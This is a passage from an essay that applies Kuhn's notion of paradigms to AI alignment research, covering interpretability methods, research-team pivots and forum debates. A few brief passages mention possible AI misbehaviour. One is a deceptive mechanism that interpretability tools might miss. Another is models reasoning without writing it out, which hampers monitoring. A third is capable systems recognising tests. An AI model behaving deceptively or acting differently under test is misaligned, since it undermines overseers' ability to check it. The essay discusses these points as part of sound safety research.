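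In the current version, each matrix of parameters *W* becomes approximately a sum of simple pieces, each made from two vectors *U* and *V*. When the network applies the matrix to an activity vector *x*, it gets

Wx ≈ Σ U_c (V_c · x)

Each piece outputs its own direction *U*, scaled by how far *x* points along its *V*. If *x* is perpendicular to *V*, the piece contributes nothing, so researchers can delete it for that input. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle mechanisms that share neurons.

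Sharkey argued that decomposing a network's parameters could, in theory, resolve most of the second wave's anomalies. A feature would be whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. A mechanism could extend over several layers or attention heads without needing a special definition. Feature splitting should be limited because the pieces must add up to the original parameters, whereas researchers can keep adding entries to a dictionary.

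Shai was not convinced that the change was fundamental. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found that it still read well. Another reader pointed out that researchers could explain many small components and be left with a large one they could not explain. The components would add up correctly, but the unexplained one might contain the most important mechanism. Sharkey replied to Shai that he had never called the method a new wave and expected it to keep most of the second wave's ideas.

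It has made progress since then, but only at a small scale. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called the first version impractical because it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and they proposed a replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The stochastic version tested whether pieces were unnecessary by removing random combinations of them. The new one searches for the combinations whose removal would do the most damage, so a piece is less likely to look unnecessary by luck.

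Bushnaq and colleagues compared their results with those of transcoders, a second-wave method that imitates a network's layers with simpler functions. Their pieces were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders', split less, and reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active pieces. They also broke attention layers into functions that several heads carry out together. One pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a demonstration, they hand-edited the part of the model that predicts emotions.

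These results address several items on Sharkey's list, but it is less clear whether they carry over to large models. In May 2026, a forum summary of the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Two months later, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) wrote that scaling it up was costly and risky because it takes vast amounts of computing. They proposed decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs. In a four-layer model, they extracted the parts that deal with CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

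A commenter on the forum summary raised a concern that more computing power would not resolve. The method favours pieces that matter for only a small share of words, but a mechanism that made a model deceptive might be active much of the time, especially after the later stages of training. The method might then be worst at finding what safety researchers most want to see.

Sharkey also said that a third wave would need a new consensus. Most of the people who developed the method work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, or have collaborated with its researchers. The two best-known interpretability teams have taken a different approach.

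### The crisis at the end of 2026

According to Kuhn, a crisis ends when scientists solve the problem by ordinary means, leave it for a later generation, or adopt a new paradigm. By December 2026, interpretability researchers were trying all three, and none had been generally accepted.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress by experiment, and Nanda recommends testable tasks on today's models in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*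 (2026) that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them, and recent incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. This is weaker evidence of a crisis than it first appears, since a team can postpone a long project simply because it has something more pressing to do.

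Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original polysemantic neurons and now works at Goodfire, has tried to solve the problem by ordinary means. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. The neuron that responded to cats and cars had looked like an arbitrary mixture, but he now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). When he retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

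In a preliminary study of a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, often with related offshoots, and that he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

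If Cammarata is right, the anomaly that ended the first wave resembles the eighteenth-century error about the moon's orbit, where people had misapplied a sound theory. Researchers could go back to studying neurons directly, in what he calls "rapid normal science". Much of the second wave would have been a detour, and there would be less need for a third.

Early responses were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far.

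Some support came from Linsefors (2026), one of the people behind parameter decomposition. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* argues that a typical language model compresses features in the channel that carries information between layers, but not in its neurons. Part of the evidence is that parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there were neurons. On this view, the second wave and Cammarata are right about different parts of the network.

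Others have begun to test how much neurons simplify interpretation. Cammarata's colleagues had kept only the most active neurons for each word in one model and found that its predictions were only slightly worse with about 8 per cent of the neurons in the parts it was using. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, which found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each word still rose about twentyfold. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons make sense one at a time, people would still have to read a great many of them to explain a single prediction.

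## Whether to try to bring a paradigm about

The prefix "pre-" suggests that alignment will eventually get a paradigm and that researchers should try to bring one about, but Kuhn's history establishes neither. He worked backwards from sciences that had matured, so his examples cannot show how many divided fields stay divided. Even if a paradigm is coming, researchers may be unable to speed it up, or may do harm by settling on one too early.

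Some people treat looking for a paradigm as part of the field's work. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes agent foundations as a field that is trying to find a paradigm, without discussing whether it should. Others have debated whether researchers should try to find one.

### Normal science as a requirement

One case for seeking a paradigm comes from a student's paper for a graduate seminar in the philosophy of science, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student argues that researchers can solve alignment only if AI safety first reaches normal science.

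In the student's account, the lack of a paradigm makes every research agenda look about equally promising. The three main directions the student counted as of 2022 were agent foundations, "prosaic" work on systems like today's, and assistance games, in which an AI system helps a person while learning what that person wants. Researchers did not agree on which was most likely to succeed, and most were confused about their own subject. The field also lacked the journals, regular conferences and professorships that organised disciplines have. It has more of these now, including the Alignment Journal. But Kuhn treated journals as a sign that a group had already accepted a paradigm, so founding a journal does not create one.

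The student lists nine things that a paradigm would do for AI safety:

- prepare students to join the research community
- pick out the facts that are worth establishing precisely
- define specific problems
- give criteria for choosing problems
- guarantee that the problems have stable solutions
- provide methods and standards for solving them
- aim at quantitative laws
- make predictions
- explain phenomena satisfactorily

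The list draws on the problem, method and theory senses, and describes what people gain from having a paradigm. Of these gains, the guarantee of solutions applies least well to alignment. Kuhn's scientists can be confident of finding solutions partly because they choose problems they expect to be soluble, but alignment researchers can't drop their problem if it turns out to be too hard. A paradigm might assure them that its puzzles can be solved, but not that solving them would make a very powerful AI system safe.

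The student's best argument is that Boyle, Coulomb and Joule did not find their laws from measurements alone, because they needed theoretical commitments to decide what to measure. Coulomb, for example, relied on what electricians already accepted about electrical fluid. This shows that a paradigm helps people find laws, but not that people can set out to create a paradigm.

The student also compares alignment researchers to alchemists, who were unsure of their methods but agreed about their aims: the philosopher's stone, eternal youth and health, and turning one metal into another. Perhaps somebody could trace how alchemy became chemistry, then look for alignment's equivalent of phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off) and later of oxygen. The student admits that science does not change so simply. The comparison is also discouraging, because chemistry did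 not deliver the philosopher's stone or eternal youth, and it matured partly because chemists gave up on them. Chemists also worked with phlogiston for most of the eighteenth century before Lavoisier replaced it.

To bring a paradigm about sooner, the student recommends that philosophers clarify concepts such as agency and intelligence. One objection is that philosophers have rarely sped up a science. The student answers that scientists have often acknowledged the need for philosophical thinking. That is a reason to welcome philosophers, but not evidence that they can produce a paradigm. The student's other suggestion, to use AI models for alignment research, has worked better. The student expected the models to review literature and write summaries, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents now devise and test training methods. But those agents worked on failures that people had already defined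 and learned to measure.

Another forum writer gives a more practical reason to want a paradigm. The writer argues that money is hard to turn into progress on alignment, partly because people in a preparadigmatic field struggle to work in parallel the way Wikipedia's many contributors did.

### Shimi's three kinds of work

In a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Adam Shimi objected to giving the whole field one paradigm. He began by saying that when he reads a new post there, his best guess about how it fits into the field comes from its author and a few keywords, which usually connect it to a school such as Christiano's or MIRI's.

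In complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, Shimi doesn't need to know who wrote a paper. Most papers contain one of a few types of result. A paper might present an algorithm, prove a lower bound on the time or memory any algorithm would need, or show that a problem is complete for a class, meaning that it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as anything else in it. People with basic training can interpret each type and see how it helps the field define classes of problems and prove that they differ. Shimi concludes that complexity theory is paradigmatic and alignment is not. He uses "paradigm" to mean shared assumptions about theories, interesting problems and how to evaluate solutions, so he too combines several senses of the word.

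His alternative starts from a deliberately vague statement of the goal, "Make AIs well-behaved". Here "AIs" stands for whatever systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" for what people actually want those systems to do. He then separates three kinds of work:

- Defining makes one of these terms more exact. Research on when people will build advanced AI helps to define "AIs".
- Exploring works out what a definition implies. Someone who assumes that future systems will use deep learning can study the aspects of deep learning that matter for alignment.
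- Solving assumes a definition of each term, then looks for a way to make such systems behave well or for a proof that some approach cannot work.

Exploring may seem redundant, but people can't see all the consequences of a definition as soon as they have written it down.

One of Shimi's three examples of solving uses HCH, Christiano's idealised picture of a person who answers questions with the help of assistants, who can each call on assistants of their own.

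| Meaning of "AIs" | Meaning of "well-behaved" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning models that answer questions | Following HCH | Iterated amplification, a proposed training scheme |
| Deep-learning systems that learn from rewards | Fitting observed human behaviour | A proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's values, even if one prefers simple explanations |
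| Agents that are part of the world they reason about | Dealing reasonably with uncertainty about logic | Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them |

He doesn't expect all research to fit neatly into one of the three kinds. The paper on logical inductors both defined a standard for reasoning and showed how to meet it, while Wentworth's work on abstraction did not really belong to any of them. He also doesn't think researchers must finish defining the terms before they look for solutions. He argues that every proposed solution already assumes something about both terms, and that readers could more easily see where it fits if its authors stated their assumptions.

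Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had made a similar demand that research include a model of what AI will look like and a model of how it will fail. Shimi asks what people want from AI rather than what could go wrong.

### Two ways for a single paradigm to fail

One of the two straightforward ways Shimi sees to turn alignment into a single paradigm is for all researchers to study a basic concept such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make alignment no longer seem difficult. He is willing to suppose that this would work, but he asks how long it would take. He says that a field's first paradigm is usually unsuited to questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and that moving from the first to the later ones takes decades at best and sometimes centuries. Since advanced AI may arrive sooner, he would not put every researcher on a theory of agency.

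Alternatively, researchers could fix what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean and require everyone to work on the resulting problem. That would give them a well-defined setting for progress, but Shimi asks, "Progress towards what?" He thinks researchers know too little, especially about what "well-behaved" means, to choose one version of the problem for the whole field.

The warning about agency applies to people who use "preparadigmatic" in the theory sense, because they might get their unifying theory too late. The warning about a fixed problem applies to those who use the problem sense, because researchers could all agree on a wrong description of the problem.

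The argument about time is less certain than it looks, because it extrapolates from sciences in which people did all the research, and AI systems now do some of it. Smaller groups can also move faster. For example, interpretability researchers took up superposition in 2022, and by 2025 Sharkey was describing a crisis, though they still have no accepted replacement.

### How much of a paradigm is Shimi's framing?

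Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about when advanced AI might arrive, replied that Shimi had drawn his distinctions too sharply. He argued that research naturally forms clusters, and that people draw the boundaries of fields partly around them. Both fields and paradigms can contain smaller ones, and some clusters are better organised than others, so being paradigmatic is a matter of degree. By that standard, Shimi was trying to make alignment more paradigmatic. Kokotajlo approved because he thought Shimi's framing was flexible enough to avoid the dangers Shimi had described.

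Shimi basically agreed. He said that an earlier draft had argued that alignment should become paradigmatic, and that he had rewritten it to hint that this was the right way to do so.

The framing counts as a mild paradigm under the broad definitions that many alignment writers use, because it offers a common vocabulary. But it isn't a paradigm in the exemplar sense, since it contains no solved problem for others to imitate. Someone who learns that a post is about defining "well-behaved" still doesn't know how to produce a good definition or recognise one. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah edited, called the framing a framework for thinking about possible paradigms and "explicitly _not_ a paradigm".

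Kokotajlo thought Shimi could have argued more simply that it was too early to choose a paradigm. Shimi answered that this was only half of his argument. The other half was that even a mature alignment field would need separate places for defining its terms and for solving the problem, because the field exists to solve a problem rather than to explain a phenomenon.

Kokotajlo also asked what anyone should do differently, since researchers were already proposing approaches that might become the paradigm and seemed good at not committing to one too early. Shimi replied that people should split each proposal into its assumptions about AI, its assumptions about good behaviour and its solution, which would show where the proposals really disagreed. He planned to try this with two colleagues by reviewing forum posts, including some that did not fit the framing.

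Another reader thought it natural for alignment to have several paradigms because it resembles engineering more than science, an objection Kwa also raised. Programmers, for example, can repeat a step by writing a loop or by writing a function that calls itself. Each technique can do whatever the other can, and nobody would benefit from making people who use one describe their work in terms of the other.

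A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum develops the comparison with engineering. Car and locomotive engineers use similar scientific principles and can work side by side without either group's approach having to replace the other's. But their choice of paradigm affects what people build, whereas the laws of nature stay the same whichever theory physicists prefer. The post therefore proposes comparing approaches to AI by how reliably their systems work in varied conditions, how economical those systems are and how well people can control them.

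The writer tried these criteria on Eric Drexler's proposal to think of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. Some critics thought the services would turn into agents anyway, some thought that making them safe would require safe agents, and others thought agents would be more useful or cheaper. A supporter might be able to answer one of these objections but not another. People who compare paradigms this way are deliberately choosing which one to develop, so they need some idea of what they want from it, but they don't need the whole field to choose the same one.

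### Is anyone in a hurry?

One commenter doubted that anyone held the view Shimi was attacking. The commenter had often heard people say that being preparadigmatic made alignment confusing, but not that it should become paradigmatic soon. Shimi may have mistaken that complaint for a call to establish a paradigm. Kokotajlo also asked for links to examples of the view, but Shimi had none because the subject had come up only in personal conversations.

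Later writers recommended something close to what Shimi rejected. The seminar student treats normal science as a requirement, and *The role of academia in AI Safety* tells people who think the field is preparadigmatic that "we have to get over it". The post calls for more academic papers that give concrete solutions to concrete subproblems. But its writer would be happy with many paradigms, so the post does not defend the single paradigm that Shimi rejected.

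A commenter called Steven answered that well-defined, widely accepted problems would be great, but "you can't just wish that into existence!" Steven thought alignment was preparadigmatic because researchers were still searching for the right paradigms, not by choice. Another commenter suspected that anyone who usefully simplified the problem might already have solved its hardest part. The post's writer thought that pursuing slightly wrong measures would still be better than being unable to measure much progress.

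Later work gives each side some support. Researchers wrote down concrete subproblems, including the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, and some of these made progress possible. But researchers still disagree about what many of the benchmark scores mean. A deliberate effort can produce clearly stated problems without getting rival researchers to agree that they are the right ones.

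Steven also wrote that nobody wants the field to be preparadigmatic. The commenter who reported that funders in effective altruism wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research was less sure. The commenter warned that such funding gives researchers an incentive never to get past that stage, and that people who reject every existing paradigm as deeply flawed have an excuse not to read one another's work or think about the policies it might support. The commenter based this mainly on impressions of which forum posts received many votes. The bias is plausible, but nobody in the exchange tried to measure it.

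### Going through cycles of paradigms

In the LessWrong dialogue, the member of the site's team had come to think that the field should aim to be able to create a paradigm, go through a crisis and create another, rather than simply to "become paradigmatic". They had previously assumed, at least implicitly, that most of the work happens once a field has a paradigm, so the field should get one quickly. They now thought that getting the paradigm right was at least as much of the work.

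The other speaker asked whether the first goal would lead to the second anyway, since people who use a paradigm find cases it handles badly. The team member wasn't sure, because clear failures could make the next paradigm easier to find, but people used to the current one might also resist changing it. The team member thought they might eventually get out of a bad paradigm, but that alignment researchers shouldn't waste time in one.

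The other speaker then questioned whether anyone could aim at a good paradigm, at least from the top down. This speaker thought paradigms depend on what individual researchers decide to pursue and on whatever spreads their ideas, such as conferences, journals and social hierarchies. People can intervene in all of these but have little control over which paradigm results. The team member largely agreed, and so preferred to improve how researchers evaluate one another's work.

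A reader of the dialogue suggested other ways to help a new paradigm form. People can state the old paradigm's assumptions explicitly, which often makes it clearer where they might fail. They can also create a place for the new work, since those who are content with the old paradigm have little reason to join. But the reader warned that critics who agree a paradigm is flawed may want to go in so many directions that none attracts enough people.

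The aim of going through cycles assumes the evaluative sense, since the team member cares whether a paradigm is good as well as whether people share it. Kuhn's account makes that aim reasonable, because even very successful paradigms have been replaced. But on his account, scientists also notice anomalies because their paradigm has given them exact expectations, which they usually get by taking it seriously for a long time. A field that held every paradigm loosely, so as to be ready to replace it, might be slower to find out what was wrong with it. Another reader partly avoids this problem by advising the field to set down some principles tentatively, explore their consequences for a while, then step back and ask whether it is going in the right direction.

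### Agreeing on what success would achieve

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum dropped the word "paradigmatic" between drafts of a post about disagreements in alignment, because it implied a narrower and more rigid field than the writer wanted. The writer wanted people to agree on what each agenda would achieve if it worked, and in particular on whether it would help to align an AGI system (one at least as capable as humans across a range of domains). This did not require everyone to pursue similar research. People could agree on what an agenda would achieve and still think it unlikely to succeed or less promising than another.

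The writer argues that this agreement will not come about by itself. Scientists with rival theories can usually test them by experiment, but alignment researchers cannot test their methods on systems that nobody has built, and they disagree about how much they can learn from weaker ones. An optimist might therefore announce a solution that a pessimist regards as untested. More work within an agenda may not help, because researchers can improve interpretability tools without finding out whether the plan that depends on them is sound.

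The writer suggests that researchers state their assumptions more clearly and invite others to attack them. At a conference, for instance, they could try to identify exactly why Christiano expects a proposal to work and which step his critics reject. The writer recognises some risks. If people defer too much, one critic's poor judgement could end work on a promising approach. Examining agendas also takes time away from pursuing them.

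A commenter, Catherine, thought the most important question was whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to more capable ones. If it does, researchers can test their ideas and discard those that fail. Catherine also expected the evidence to become more informative as AI approached human ability, so people should gradually shift their time from examining assumptions to doing research. AI systems have since become far more capable, which strengthens that argument for many methods, but less so for methods that might fail when a system recognises a test, because more capable systems may be better at recognising tests.

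Oscar, another commenter, pointed out that people need experience to judge research agendas. In biology, newcomers usually start with routine lab work and assess whole lines of research only much later. Catherine replied that the researchers best able to judge agendas may do more good with their own research.

This proposal uses the method sense but requires very little. Researchers would have to agree on what a result would show, which is still hard, though they would not need a common theory, a solved problem or even the same priorities. Wentworth and Hubinger guess that they would mostly agree on which projects deserve funding. This offers some hope, but agreeing that a project is worth funding is easier than agreeing on what its success would achieve.

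### From Kuhn's description to advice

In his reply to critics in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Kuhn said that people should read his book as both description and prescription, because a theory of why science works has implications for how scientists should behave. But he did not think it was a guide to making a field mature. Some social scientists apparently hoped to improve their field's status by legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. Kuhn wrote that they were "badly misconstruing my point", and that maturity comes most surely "to those who know how to wait".

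Kuhn identified paradigms in hindsight. Nobody can be sure until years later that an achievement has attracted a lasting group of adherents. Franklin was trying to explain the Leyden jar, not to provide electricians with a paradigm. A funder today can pay for work that might become a paradigm, but can't guarantee that it will.

The student's list is therefore more useful for recognising a mature field than for creating one. In Kuhn's history, success usually helped to produce agreement on a paradigm. Researchers who adopted a paradigm to get the benefits of normal science would be counting on the reverse. Steven's reply and the other speaker's doubts about aiming for a paradigm are closer to Kuhn's view.

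Advice is more reliable when it doesn't require knowing which approach will win. Whether or not Kuhn is right, researchers can try to solve well-defined problems and see who builds on the results, follow Shimi in stating what they assume about future AI and good behaviour, and keep several approaches going while those assumptions remain uncertain.

Shimi later questioned how far Kuhn's ideas apply outside physics. He complained that Kuhn and other well-known philosophers of science looked for a few rules that would apply everywhere. His example was the physicist's habit of guessing that the function behind some data is simple, such as a constant or an exponential. This often works in physics, but he would not expect it to work for advanced machine learning or social processes. Physicists may likewise have found it easier to settle on a paradigm because their subject was easier to describe.

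Kuhn's advice to wait is especially hard for alignment researchers to accept. Early researchers of electricity lost little by taking about forty years to agree on a paradigm. But AI companies will keep building and releasing more powerful systems whether or not alignment research matures, so people have to judge the safety of those systems with the methods they have.
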